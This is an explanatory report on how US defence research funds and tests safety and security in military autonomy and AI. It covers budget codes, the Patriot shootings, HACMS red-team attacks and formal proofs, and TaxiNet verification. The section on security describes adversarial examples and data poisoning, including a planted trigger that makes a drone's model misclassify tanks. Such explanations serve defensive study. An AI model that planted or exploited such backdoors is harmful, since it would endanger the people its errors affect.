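# Safety and security provisions in military autonomy and AI research programmes

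## How defence research is funded, and what counts as safety and security work

Military research on autonomy and artificial intelligence (AI) is the work that a defence ministry pays for before it has a product to buy, such as studies of how machines learn, experiments with self-flying aircraft, and prototypes of software that picks out targets in video. Safety and security provisions are the tasks, budget lines, requirements and tests within that research that are meant to keep the product from failing dangerously or being easily compromised by an attack. In the United States, which has the fullest public record, whether anyone has to study how a system fails depends on the stage of the work and on who wrote the list of tasks.

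The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) puts the US total for research, development, test and evaluation at $143.7 billion in fiscal year 2025. The Department of Defense (DoD), which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025, spends that money through the armed services and agencies such as the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which takes on high-risk research.

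### From basic research to the field

DoD sorts the money by the kind of work it buys and gives each kind a code, from 6.1 to 6.8. The table illustrates the codes with a small drone that has a camera and a model, which is software trained on thousands of labelled photographs to sort what the camera sees into tanks, lorries, buses and so on. The Congressional Research Service's *Department of Defense Research, Development, Test, and Evaluation (RDT&E)* (2022) reproduces the official definitions used in the table. The sums are what DoD asked Congress for in April 2026, from the Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026).

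| Code and name | What happens to the drone | Request for 2027, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| 6.1 Basic research | Scientists study how models learn shapes, with no product in mind | 2.1 |
| 6.2 Applied research | A laboratory finds out whether a model can tell a tank from a lorry from the air | 6.1 |
| 6.3 Advanced technology development | Engineers put the model on a prototype and try it on a range or in simulation | 17.4 |
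| 6.4 Advanced component development and prototypes | A near-complete drone flies in realistic conditions | 103.8 |
| 6.5 System development and demonstration | A company readies it for production; testers try production-standard examples | 48.3 |
| 6.6 Management support | Test ranges, laboratories, studies | 13.6 |
| 6.7 Operational system development | Engineers upgrade drones that units already fly | 132.8 |
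| 6.8 Software pilot programmes | Software teams develop, test and buy in one continuous cycle | 2.0 |

Codes 6.1 to 6.3 make up the science and technology programme, and most of the public evidence about safety research concerns them. They received $18.9 billion in 2025, or 13 per cent of the total. In the 2027 request their share falls to between 7 and 8 per cent, about $25.7 billion out of $343.7 billion, because the request increases funding for the later stages far more. The largest autonomy line in the budget, for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, is in 6.4, so a count of safety work that covers only science and technology will miss it. The request raises that line from $226 million to $54.6 billion, more than twice the entire science and technology programme. Nearly all of the increase is "mandatory" money, which needs a law separate from the yearly appropriations.

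The definitions place serious testing late, in 6.5, which includes live-fire tests and the first operational tests, where testers use the product as troops would. A 6.3 project has to prove that a technology is feasible and assess whether its parts can be operated and produced. The 6.3 definition does not require a team to find out how a drone behaves in fog or when somebody tries to fool it. Because a 6.3 project need not lead to a product, a research team can fairly treat failure as a matter for a later office, though there may not be one.

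The case for starting work on robustness early is that late tests find faults when the design is already hard to change. Konaev, Chahal and colleagues (2020) argue in *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, that attention to robustness early in a technology's life could ease the difficulties that learned systems will meet in formal testing.

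### Who decides

Department leaders set priorities, laboratories and research agencies propose projects to meet them, senior officials review the proposals, and the comptroller's staff turn those that pass into a budget request. *Defense Research and Engineering* (2026), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO), reports that almost two years can pass between proposal and funding. Researchers who discover a weakness today may therefore wait that long for a separate project to address it, unless a manager can fit the work into an existing one.

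Congress then decides how much money to give and for what. The armed services committees examine the plans in hearings. *To Receive Testimony on the Science and Technology Priorities* (2026) is the transcript of one that the Senate Armed Services Committee held in May 2026. The appropriations committees provide the money and can increase or cut individual budget lines.

Within the department, the under secretary for research and engineering, who is the chief technology officer, oversees DARPA and writes the science and technology strategy. But the Army, Navy and Air Force draw up their own research budgets, and GAO found that the under secretary has no legal power to certify them. GAO recommended that Congress consider granting that power. Without it, the under secretary can urge the Army to fund a study of deceptive inputs but has no formal power to hold up an Army budget that omits one.

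The programme manager has the most direct say over a programme's content, deciding what problem it will attack and writing that into a solicitation, the public call for bids. DARPA's *Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD)*, the call for a programme on defending models, named Hava Siegelmann as manager and split the work into two technical areas, with several awards planned for one and a single award for the other. A manager who wants failures studied puts that requirement in the solicitation, because contractors bid on what the call contains and have little reason to budget for work that nobody requested.

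Contractors still decide a good deal themselves. In DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), a prospective bidder asked whether to budget for commercial AI equipment to examine for vulnerabilities. DARPA replied that it would supply some things, but that it "wouldn't hurt to budget some funding for equipment." How thoroughly a team can attack a system may depend on small budgeting choices like this one.

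The independent tester, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), has a separate appropriation, so the people who judge a system do not depend for their budget on the people who built it. The director's staff also follow research. DOT&E's *GARD* (2022), published on the office's website, is a short profile of the DARPA programme. But following a research programme does not give the staff a say in its tasks.

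### How to read a budget book

Each year the services and agencies send Congress justification books, which describe the work in three tiers. The largest is the *program element*, which has its own number. Program elements contain *projects*, and projects contain what Konaev and colleagues call *components*, which are usually individual research programmes.

DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019) gives a typical example of safety research that is not visible at the top level of a budget. Program element 0602303E, Information and Communications Technology, had $405.0 million in fiscal 2019. That included $96.9 million for project IT-04, on AI and "human-machine symbiosis", of which $17.5 million was for Assured Autonomy, a component that sought ways to guarantee the safety of systems that learn.

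The choice of tier also changes the totals. For fiscal 2018 to 2020, Konaev and colleagues put DARPA's AI research at $1.6 billion when they added up components, $3.1 billion when they added up program elements, and $4.2 billion when they also counted AI work in elements not labelled as AI. They consider the component figure the most accurate but probably too low, because some projects have no breakdown.

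The descriptions are only a few paragraphs long, each service writes them differently, and Konaev and colleagues suspect that some managers mention AI because it is fashionable. Other entries are left out altogether because they are classified. Forecast International's *DARPA's Advanced Technology Development and Commercialization* (2026), a market analysis, identifies one classified DARPA project for which the agency requested $974 million in 2026, but outsiders cannot tell whether it includes any safety work.

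DARPA has also reorganised its budget. The budget element that once included Assured Autonomy had $353 million in 2025 and disappears from the Department of War's list after that. Its successors have broader titles, such as "Warfighting Performance" and "Making, Maintaining, Supply Chain and Logistics", and it is hard to trace a line of safety research from the old element to the new ones.

### Autonomy and AI

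Officials often use "autonomy" and "AI" interchangeably. DARPA's *Assured Autonomy* describes autonomy as the ability to reach goals independently, or with minimal supervision, in complex and unpredictable surroundings. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises DoD, distinguishes autonomous systems, which can choose among courses of action, from automated ones, which follow fixed rules. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reported in October 2026 that DoD counts a machine as AI if it can do work that would ordinarily take a person's intelligence, such as spotting patterns or learning from experience.

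The drone can have either without much of the other. If it streams video to a base where a model marks the vehicles for an analyst, there is AI but very little autonomy. DoD's Maven project, which began in 2017, does roughly this with imagery and video. If instead the drone plans its own way around a storm by means of rules that programmers wrote out in full, it has autonomy and no machine learning. (By DoD's loose definition some people would call those rules AI too. The border is soft.)

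Konaev and colleagues found that 198 of the 287 AI components in the 2020 budget books also concerned autonomy, while 591 of the 789 autonomy components contained no AI keyword. The most important distinction for safety is between behaviour that engineers wrote by hand and behaviour that a model learned from data. Engineers can read a hand-written rule and reason about what it will do, but machine-learned parts "lack the necessary mathematical framework to provide guarantees on correctness" (DARPA, 2020).

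### Safety, security, robustness and assurance

*Safety* is freedom from unacceptable harm caused by a system's own failures or unexpected behaviour. For example, if the drone's model was trained on photographs from a single summer, it might label a bus full of civilians as a troop lorry when the drone flies over snow in low January sun, even though nobody has interfered with it.

*Security* work protects a system, its data or its model from deliberate interference. For example, an enemy crew might paint a pattern on a tank so that a model classifies it as a bus. The painted tank is an *adversarial example*, an input that somebody has altered on purpose to make a model get it wrong. DARPA (2019) gave a well-known case from the road, in which a self-driving car's model read an altered stop sign as a 45 mile-an-hour speed limit, though a human driver would have read it correctly.

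An attacker can also target the model itself. As Nextgov's *The Pentagon Wants to Stop Enemies From 'Poisoning' AI* (2019) explained, a model learns by finding relationships in its training data, and someone who manipulates that process can sway its later decisions. For the drone, an attacker might add a few hundred photographs of tanks with a yellow square on the turret, all labelled "bus". The finished model would do well in ordinary trials, where no tank has a yellow square, but fail when the enemy painted the square on its tanks. Researchers call such a planted behaviour a *trojan*. An enemy can also exploit a model without altering it, by copying it from a crashed drone and testing camouflage patterns against the copy until one works.

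*Robustness* means maintaining performance when conditions differ from those of training, whether because of snow or because an enemy has painted its vehicles to fool the model. The two causes need different tests because an enemy can deliberately look for weak points. A model that correctly labels 98 in 100 vehicles on random flights over a winter may still fail every time against an opponent who has worked out what the mislabelled vehicles had in common.

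*Assurance* is justified confidence, based on evidence, that a system has the properties its makers claim. The drone could be safe but have no assurance if nobody had gathered the evidence. The other aims sometimes conflict. A drone that lands whenever its model is unsure may be safer for the people below, but it gives an enemy a way to bring it down and take the model.

### The forms a provision can take

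Sometimes the ministry devotes a whole programme to safety or security, as with Assured Autonomy and GARD. SABER, which DARPA launched in 2025, is to set up a team that attacks AI-enabled air and ground vehicles on the military's behalf, according to ExecutiveGov's *DARPA Announces Securing AI for Battlefield Effective Robustness Program*. Such programmes are easy to find and count in a budget. However, they mostly produce methods and tools, which benefit the vehicle-recognising drone only once its own team adopts them.

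A provision can also be a task inside a programme that exists to build something else. Programmes vary in whether they list such tasks, as two entries in DARPA's 2019 book show. HACCS was developing software agents that would enter networks of hijacked computers and disable the malicious code there. DARPA wanted the agents to have few side effects on the host systems, and planned to evaluate their behaviour in contained environments in 2020. That is safety work, but it has no separate budget figure, since the $22.5 million for the year covers the whole programme. RFMLS was teaching machines to recognise particular radio transmitters. Its listed plans cover building the algorithms, testing their performance and fitting them to hardware, but don't mention an enemy imitating someone else's signal, which is an obvious tactic. The contractors may still have studied it, because a half-page entry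 leaves out a great deal. This is the main difficulty in treating an omission as evidence of neglect, and it also applies to the 2020 finding that most programme descriptions mention no safety or security attributes.

The remaining form is a condition on the money. A ministry could hold back the drone team's second-year funds until the team had reported how the model performed over snow and against painted tanks. Congress often attaches conditions to research money, but many of them protect its control over spending and have nothing to do with safety. For 2026 the Senate Appropriations Committee published a threshold of $15 million for "reprogramming", the shifting of money from one approved purpose to another. In research accounts the threshold applies to program elements, so an agency can move money out of a safety programme and into another component of the same element without reaching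 it. Congress can also direct money towards a subject. In fiscal 2019 it added $25 million to DARPA's project IT-04 under the title "Foundational and Applied Artificial Intelligence", a title with no reference to safety. Department-wide rules on AI and autonomous weapons, which DoD issued or revised from 2020, impose another kind of condition. A condition takes almost no effort to write, but it has force only if somebody checks the results and is prepared to stop the payments.

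## Before 2017: the limits of testing an autonomous system at the end

Most weapons programmes gain confidence that a system works by testing the finished product. Defence scientists came to doubt this approach for autonomous systems partly because of Patriot, an air defence system that had already been used in one war when its missiles killed three friendly airmen in a later one.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

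Patriot's computer tracks objects by radar, classifies them and shows the crew which ones are threats. When the United States and its allies invaded Iraq in 2003, they brought about 60 Patriot batteries, mainly to stop Iraqi ballistic missiles. The batteries could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), the batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they protected. Eight of these engagements clearly succeeded and the ninth probably did. The batteries also shot down two friendly aircraft.

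The first was a British Tornado, ZG710, descending towards its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the Royal Air Force (RAF) inquiry, reports that the Patriot computer's criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they were based on the many types available worldwide, not just those Iraq might have. As the Tornado began its descent, its flight profile met these criteria. A symbol on the Patriot crew's screen showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. The battery sent out an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, a radio query that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, and the missile killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator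 instantly.

The crew had followed their US Army training to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system." That training had focused on generic threats and given little attention to false alarms. If they had held fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. The crew also had very little information to check the computer's classification against. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached headquarters through a neighbouring battery's radio and could not see the wider air picture. The battery lacked the codes for the unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its encrypted mode was working, but the Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably in the power supply, and no cockpit warning alerted the airmen.

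On 2 April a Patriot missile hit a US Navy F/A-18C and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White (The Register, 2004). This time the system had misidentified the aircraft as a ballistic missile.

The inquiries placed the blame differently. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's failed transponder and concluded that the Patriot crew had followed the rules. The RAF board listed eight contributory factors, five of which concerned the battery: its classification criteria, rules of engagement, training and firing doctrine, isolation, and IFF procedures. An Army briefing pointed to the crews' skills. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reported that Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some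 of the skills they needed to track other aircraft had declined.

The Defense Science Board reviewed the war as a whole. Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic, which would make sense under a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq the crews faced nine missiles among some 41,000 friendly flights. The Board wanted operators to have more control, supported by new software, displays and training. It also noted that the encrypted IFF mode had performed poorly in many exercises before the war, and was "puzzled" that nobody had had the resolve to fix it.

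So exercises had already exposed one of the faults. It was much harder to foresee the combination of a silent transponder, a descent towards the battery, a crew cut off from the wider picture, and criteria broad enough to include an aeroplane. According to the RAF board, a working transponder alone would have prevented the shooting.

### What the Defense Science Board said about testing and trust

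By the end of the decade, the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan had brought unmanned aircraft and ground robots into heavy use. The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) found that no unmanned autonomous system had formally completed operational testing before being fielded. Urgent need had pushed prototypes to the front, and troops often learned to use them in combat. The Board called many designs brittle because they coped badly with situations their designers had not planned for. It cited research on the Patriot missile system and pointed to friendly-fire deaths as a sign that automation brings new ways to fail.

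Holding the missed tests would not have solved the problem. In a traditional trial, testers repeat an action, measure the response and compare it with a written specification. An autonomous vehicle may reach its goal by a route that nobody wrote down, so testers have to judge whether its decisions were sound, which is much harder to score. Range safety procedures also restrict testing. Safety officers plan a path for the vehicle and often abort the test if it strays, sometimes wrecking the vehicle. A drone that sensibly re-plans its route around an obstacle could have its trial aborted for doing so. Ranges have been able to give long-range missiles more freedom because engineers can model how a missile fails and calculate the risk to people nearby. The Board found that nobody could yet model an autonomous system well enough to do the same.

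It therefore called for a coordinated science and technology programme to emphasise four subjects, one of which was test and evaluation. The research questions included how to define test cases for systems that do not respond the same way each time, how to measure an operator's trust, and how to make the reasons for a machine's decisions visible. This would move some of the work on testing into budget codes 6.1 to 6.3, years ahead of the 6.5 stage where formal trials normally happen.

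The Department of Defense had asked the Board how to use autonomy "more aggressively", and the Board concluded that commanders and operators were holding back partly because they did not trust the systems to behave as intended. Assurance research got onto the agenda as a way to field more autonomous systems. By May 2015 it had its own plan, the department's *Technology Investment Strategy 2015-2018* (2015), from a working group on test, evaluation, verification and validation.

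The Defense Science Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) concluded that making sure a system responds properly to every possible input "will exceed the capability of conventional testing." It proposed that teams run thousands of cases in simulation, measure the results statistically, and then use real trials to check that vehicle and simulator agree at the extremes. It judged the Defense Department's methods inadequate for software that keeps learning in service. Such software may have no single correct answer to test against, and it changes with experience, so a certificate issued at delivery soon goes out of date. The Board wanted testing to continue throughout the system's life, and suggested practising on logistics software, where experts can readily tell a good plan from a bad one.

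In its 2016 study, the Board warned against trusting autonomous systems too much as well as too little. The Patriot crews are a fair example of too much trust. Operators need to be able to see when a machine has left the conditions it can handle, and to step in. Investigators need a record of why it acted as it did. The Board also observed that designers of commercial systems rarely have to plan for an opponent who is trying to defeat their systems. An enemy might even "mis-train" a learning system by feeding it misleading situations. The Board recommended using red teams, which attack a system on its owner's behalf, at every stage from the first concept onwards.

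These were the judgements of expert panels, and they explained the problem better than how to solve it. *Trustworthy Autonomy*, a later study by Porter, Bieber and colleagues of how to test such systems, remarked that the Board's reports and others like them had only partially touched on how the department would certify safety and performance. Some of the advice eventually became official guidance. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) tells testers that autonomy demands "iterative approaches" to evaluation, but the department was also shrinking its operational testing office that year.

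### How many trials are enough

A short calculation shows why testing at the end runs out of road. Suppose that a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, and that the trials are independent, so that the result of one gives no information about the next. The chance of *n* trials in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers who want 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below *p* must run enough trials that a system as bad as *p* would get through without a failure at most 5 per cent of the time:

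(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*). The numerator is about −3 and, for small *p*, the denominator is about −*p*, so the minimum number of trials is about 3/*p*.

Take again the drone whose model sorts vehicles. To show that it labels a bus as a tank less than once in a thousand times, testers need about 3,000 trials on buses without a mistake. If they see one mistake, they have to work with the chance of getting either none or one:

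(1 − *p*)ⁿ + *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05

Showing that a system's error rate is below one in a thousand takes about 4,740 trials if one mistake is allowed. Tests this strict also reject good systems. A drone with a true error rate of one in 3,000, three times better than required, has only a 37 per cent chance of completing 3,000 trials without a mistake. Planning for 4,740 trials with one mistake allowed raises its chance of passing to 53 per cent.

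The number of tests needed grows as the stakes rise. The Defense Science Board pointed out that 60 Patriot batteries and 41,000 flights created millions of occasions for a battery to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very improbable failure could kill somebody. If the Army had rehearsed all 41,000 flights beforehand and no battery had fired at a friendly aircraft, the rehearsal would have shown only, by the 3/*p* rule, that the rate was below about one wrongful shooting in 13,700 flights. The real war had two in 41,000. At that rate, a full rehearsal would have had about a one in seven chance of producing no wrongful shootings.

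Nobody can run trials on this scale. Each realistic trial needs a range, a vehicle, a safety crew and something for the system to look at. At ten flights a day and one trial per flight, the drone's 3,000 trials would take 300 days.

Real trials are also not independent. Flights on the same afternoon share the same light, ground and parked vehicles, so software that mislabels a bus on one pass will tend to do it again on the next. To allow for this, statisticians divide the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of trials in a batch and ρ measures how alike the results within a batch are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If the team makes 30 flights on each of 100 days and ρ is just 0.1, its 3,000 flights provide roughly as much information as 770 independent ones, enough to show an error rate below about one in 250. These calculations cover only chance errors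 in the conditions on the range, not the weak points that an enemy would look for.

When a drone's model is retrained on new photographs, the count of test trials restarts from zero, because the earlier trials tested different software with different errors. A team that retrained every month would therefore never finish a ten-month test. The old results make it likely that the new model is decent too, but estimating how likely requires an argument that retraining preserved the old behaviour, and retraining may have changed any of the model's parameters. With hand-written code, engineers can often retest only the module they changed, which is one reason the Board recommended modular designs in 2016.

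Simulation can supply the required number of flights, so the Board relied on it. But a simulated flight is useful evidence only to the extent that the simulator resembles the world, and the Board had seen programmes fail to update their models as the design changed. Another way past the 3/*p* rule is to prove a property of all the system's behaviour instead of sampling it.

### Proof and attack: the HACMS programme

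DARPA tried this from 2012 in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme, or HACMS. DARPA's *High Assurance Cyber Military Systems* gives the aim as vehicle software that is "functionally correct and satisfying appropriate safety and security properties." The programme used *formal methods*, which are mathematical techniques for specifying software and proving that it meets the specification. For example, a tester might send 10,000 radio messages to a program that copies them into memory and see no trouble. An attacker could then send a message longer than the space set aside for it, and the overflow would overwrite something important. A proof can show that the program never writes outside that space, whatever the length of the message, and a computer can check each step of the proof.

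*The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) is the programme managers' account. At the start of the programme, DARPA gave a red team of professional penetration testers six weeks with each vehicle, including its source code and documents, and they found serious weaknesses in all of them. The testers connected to a small quadcopter in flight, made it ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and flew the aircraft themselves. In 2013 they also gained enough access to Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter with room for two pilots, that they could have crashed it or sent it anywhere.

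The researchers then worked in three 18-month phases, each ending with a red-team attack on the improved vehicles. In the first phase, they rewrote much of the quadcopter's software in a language that rules out memory errors. They proved that the aircraft would discard any message that was malformed or lacked the right credentials, and that any proper message it received would eventually have its effect on the motors. The red team again had six weeks and all the source code, but this time they failed to get in.

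The second phase was more realistic, since few projects can replace all the software on an aircraft. The team divided the mission computer, which handles communications and flight plans, into two partitions, one for the critical code and one for ordinary Linux with an unverified camera application. A microkernel called seL4 kept the partitions separate. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that controls what every other program can access. The developers of seL4 had proved that its 10,000 lines of code match their specification. They spent two person-years designing and writing it and another 11 proving it correct, with a proof of about 480,000 lines.

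DARPA then gave administrator control of the Linux partition to the red team, as if an attack on it had already succeeded. The team could run anything it liked there. In a test with the quadcopter in the air, the team destroyed the camera application but could not break out of the partition or disturb the flight. The Little Bird's safety pilot noticed no difference in how the helicopter handled with the new software. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (Klein and colleagues, 2018) reports that in February 2017 the helicopter flew a course near Mesa, Arizona, under attack from rogue camera software and a virus on a USB stick, and that the pilot never had to touch the controls.

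Boeing's own engineers did most of the rebuilding. They first moved the whole mission system, unchanged, into a virtual machine on top of seL4. This step alone added no security. Next they split the system into several isolated parts with limited communication channels between them, and rewrote the critical parts to run directly on seL4. Finally, they assessed what an attacker could still do from each part.

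The proofs and the attacks made up for each other's weaknesses. In six weeks without a break-in, the attackers could try only a sample of the possible attacks, and a better team with more time might have done more. The proofs cover every input, but only if their assumptions are true, and an attacker with the source code is well placed to find a false one. HACMS also had the attackers test the system at the start and end of every phase, so the engineers still had time to act on what they found.

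### How far the methods spread

Fisher and colleagues hoped that military buyers would begin to demand proofs in their calls for bids, and that companies would then learn to supply them. In the last phase, the researchers studied how to use the tools on other military systems, including small ground robots, satellites and kits that make army trucks autonomous. In *Formal Methods at Scale*, Fisher credits the programme's success with prompting Congress to include a clause in a defence authorisation act that told the department to study HACMS and similar methods.

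*DARPA touts 'formal methods' for nipping cyber disasters in the bud* (Albon, 2025) reports that by February 2025 some of DARPA's tools were in use in established acquisition programmes, but adoption was limited and officials were still encouraging managers to take up unused tools. Kathleen Fisher, who by then ran DARPA's information innovation office, blamed a "learned helplessness" in government, where officials assumed that software would always have holes and spent billions of dollars on repairs after attacks. The seL4 microkernel has been adopted somewhat more successfully. The *Trustworthy Systems* page of UNSW, an Australian university, lists a secure communication device built on seL4 that several defence forces use.

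Part of the explanation is that proofs take years of skilled work, and one 2006 estimate put the number of formal-methods experts in the world below 5,000. Verified software also tends to arrive later and with fewer features. A programme manager would face all of these drawbacks immediately, while the attacks that verification is meant to prevent might come years later, under a different manager.

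### What the proofs left out

Wider adoption would still have left gaps, some of which the programme had accepted from the start. The researchers assumed that the hardware worked correctly and that attackers had no physical access to the vehicle during the red team's tests. Jamming was out of scope, so the proof about messages applied only to those that arrived. Klein and colleagues add that the seL4 proofs do not cover timing channels, in which the time operations take leaks one program's secrets to another. They also note that no single theorem covered the security of the whole aircraft. The link between the proved parts and the overall security analysis was still informal.

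Assumptions of this kind can fail in practice. The computer scientist John Regehr's automated tests found a total of 325 bugs in a group of compilers that included CompCert, which came with a proof of correctness. CompCert's bugs were in a part that the proof did not cover and in its model of the hardware. Regehr found no errors of the usual kind in the proved part after about six years of processor time.

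For autonomy, the largest omission was the camera application. HACMS isolated the vision software to protect the rest of the aircraft, but did not prove that the software identified objects correctly. A drone built this way would stay on its route and inside its permitted area even if its vision model, hijacked or simply mistaken, labelled a bus as a tank. Proving the model correct would require a specification, and nobody knows how to define in logic what a tank looks like from every angle and in every light. In 2017 DARPA turned to learning systems with its Assured Autonomy programme, which Route Fifty's *Self-improvement for autonomous systems* connected to the Board's finding on trust. Researchers also began trying to verify narrower properties of neural networks.

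## From 2017: checking and limiting machine-learned controllers

Nobody can prove a machine-learned controller correct in the way the HACMS researchers proved their message-handling code. Engineers can still prove narrower facts about it, search for the conditions in which it fails, and pair it with simpler software that takes over before the controller does harm. DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme, which began in 2017, tried all three. When the Air Force later let learned software fly fighter jets, it relied mainly on protections outside that software, including a pilot who could switch it off.

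### Assured Autonomy and its test vehicles

At the launch, DARPA (2017) discussed showing that a self-driving car has no more accidents per thousand miles than human drivers, an idea that was getting attention at the time. As the 3/*p* rule suggests, showing this through trials alone would require millions of them and might take decades. Simulation reduces the number of real trials but gives little confidence about rare disasters. Sandeep Neema, the programme manager, wanted developers to state explicit safety goals and gather evidence that a system met them, whereas older standards mostly prescribed a process.

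The programme concerned *learning-enabled components*, the parts of a system whose behaviour comes from training. In an aircraft, such a component might estimate position from camera images while hand-written code steers. Existing standards assumed that a human operator was involved and that the system would not change after entering service. DARPA aimed instead for *continual assurance*, in which engineers would establish provisional confidence at the design stage, then monitor and revise it in operation as the system and its surroundings changed.

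Research teams brought their tools to three organisations with vehicles to test them on. DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes the first phase, which lasted 18 months.

| Setting | Vehicle and host | Research teams | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air | Small test aircraft and a simulator, with Boeing | University of California, Berkeley; Collins Aerospace; SGT | Taxi along a runway and avoid obstacles |
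| Land | Polaris MRZR, a light military vehicle, with the Army's Ground Vehicle Systems Center | HRL Laboratories | Follow a planned path around obstacles |
| Sea | Autonomous undersea vehicle, with Northrop Grumman | Vanderbilt University; University of Pennsylvania | Inspect equipment on the seafloor without a map |

On land, HRL's researchers calculated which situations would make a neural network unsafe to use, then simulated them to check that the vehicle misbehaved. They also proved properties of the software that sorted laser-scanner readings into ground and obstacles. At sea, the learned component let the vehicle do in one mission what would usually take several. DARPA's account gives no failure rates for any of the vehicles. The taxiing teams published the most detailed numbers, and their work shows how the methods were used together.

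### The taxiing experiment

Boeing's experimental system, TaxiNet, steers an aircraft along the centreline of a runway. A neural network uses each image from a forward-facing camera on the right wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle between its nose and the runway. A short hand-written controller then calculates how far to turn the wheel. Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 m of the centreline.

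Fremont, Chiu and colleagues looked for conditions that would make the taxiing system fail in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020). The group came from Boeing and two University of California campuses. Boeing did not at first tell the Berkeley researchers which images it had used in training, so they had no hints about where the gaps might be. Their toolkit, VerifAI, ran a flight simulator repeatedly, varying the aircraft's starting position and direction, the time of day, the cloud type and the amount of rain. The aircraft could start up to 8 m from the centreline and 30 degrees off course. The aircraft passed if it came within 1.5 m of the centreline in the first 10 seconds and stayed there until the run ended at 30 seconds.

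In more than 4,000 runs, the system passed 55.2 per cent of the time and left the runway in 9.1 per cent. The starting positions were harder than those in ordinary taxiing, but the researchers had checked that a working system could always recover from them. When they repeated the failed runs and gave the controller the true position instead of the network's estimates, every run passed, which showed that the network's errors had caused all of the failures.

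Some of the causes were easy to find. The network did badly in dim early-morning light, and it veered off about 1,450 m down the runway, where a second runway crosses and the painted lines disappear. Its poor results on bright, cloudless afternoons were harder to explain. The researchers noticed that the aircraft's own shadow enters the picture shortly after noon and moves across it for the rest of the day. When they turned off shadows in the simulator, the afternoon problem went away.

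They then retrained the network on simulated images, keeping the number of images the same.

| Training images | Runs passed | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's original set | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Randomly varied conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| Evenly spread conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| Extra images of the crossing and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

The final network rarely left the runway at the crossing, though it still strayed several metres there, and away from the crossing it did worse than the other retrained networks. When the researchers tried adding pictures of the crossing to an existing training set and continuing training, the pass rate fell from 82 to 73 per cent. Fixing one fault in a learned system can create others. Fremont and colleagues wrote that a 14 per cent failure rate was "clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system", and that TaxiNet was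 a simple prototype that nobody planned to deploy.

### Proving what a network will do

Four thousand simulated runs leave out almost every possible run. Neural-network verification tries to cover all of them within a stated range. This is possible because a network is a long series of simple arithmetic steps. Suppose one unit takes two pixel values, *a* and *b*, computes 2*a* − 3*b*, and outputs zero if the result is negative. If *a* lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and *b* between 0.1 and 0.3, the result lies between −0.1 and 0.9, so the output lies between 0 and 0.9. These limits hold for all of the infinitely many pairs of values in those ranges. A verifier calculates such limits layer by layer until it has limits on the steering command.

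The limits tend to be too wide, because the calculation does not account for many units depending on the same pixels. To narrow them, the verifier can consider separately the cases where a unit outputs zero and where it does not, but each undecided unit doubles the number of cases. With 32 such units there could be more than four billion cases, although good software rules out most of them early. Boeing's network had about 100 layers and more than two million adjustable parameters.

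Researchers at Stanford therefore built a much smaller taxiing network. In *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) shrank each image to 8 by 16 greyscale pixels and gave the network only 32 units, partly so that a verifier could check the network faster.

Even then, it was hard to define which images a proof should cover. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021), funded by NASA and the National Science Foundation, addressed this problem. Nobody can write down the set of all images that look like a runway, and the space of all images is too large for a verifier to divide into cells. Dividing position and direction into 128 steps each gives 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells to check, but dividing each of an image's 128 grey pixels into 128 steps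 gives a number of cells with 270 digits.

The Stanford group got round this by training a second network to draw runway pictures. Its inputs were the aircraft's position and direction and two further numbers that captured variations such as how visible the painted dashes were. Joined to the taxiing network, it made a combined network with four inputs instead of 128. The verifier then worked as follows:

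1. For each of the 16,384 cells, it found the smallest and largest steering angle that any picture from the drawing network could produce.
2. From those angles and the aircraft's equations of motion, it listed every cell that the aircraft could reach in the next time step.
3. It repeated this until it knew everywhere the aircraft could go.

The steering rule was *φ* = −0.74*p* − 0.44*θ*, where *φ* is the wheel angle in degrees, *p* the distance from the centreline in metres and *θ* the heading error in degrees. An aircraft 3 m to one side and parallel to the runway should turn its wheel 2.2 degrees back towards the middle. If the network misjudges the distance by 1 m, the commanded angle changes by 0.74 degrees, which the verifier has to allow for.

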